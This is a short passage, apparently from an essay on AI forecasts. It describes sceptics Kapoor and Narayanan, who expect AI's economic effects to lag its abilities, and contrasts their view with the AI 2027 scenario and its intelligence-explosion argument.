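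They did not assume that this would lead to superintelligence. They saw a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable results and its performance on open-ended tasks, and they expected AI's effects to lag behind its abilities because people and organisations would change too slowly. Marcus had made a similar objection to AI 2027. If they are right, AI could reach AI 2027's early coding milestones on time and still take much longer to transform the economy. They therefore recommended reforming institutions and making society more resilient.

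Two of them, Kapoor and Narayanan, had written an article a year earlier with Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen, who co-wrote AI 2027. They therefore knew the argument for an intelligence explosion directly from the people who had made it famous. The exchange may have encouraged them to take automated research more seriously. But during that year AI also began to write most of the code at leading AI companies, which would have given any careful sceptic a reason to take automated research more seriously.
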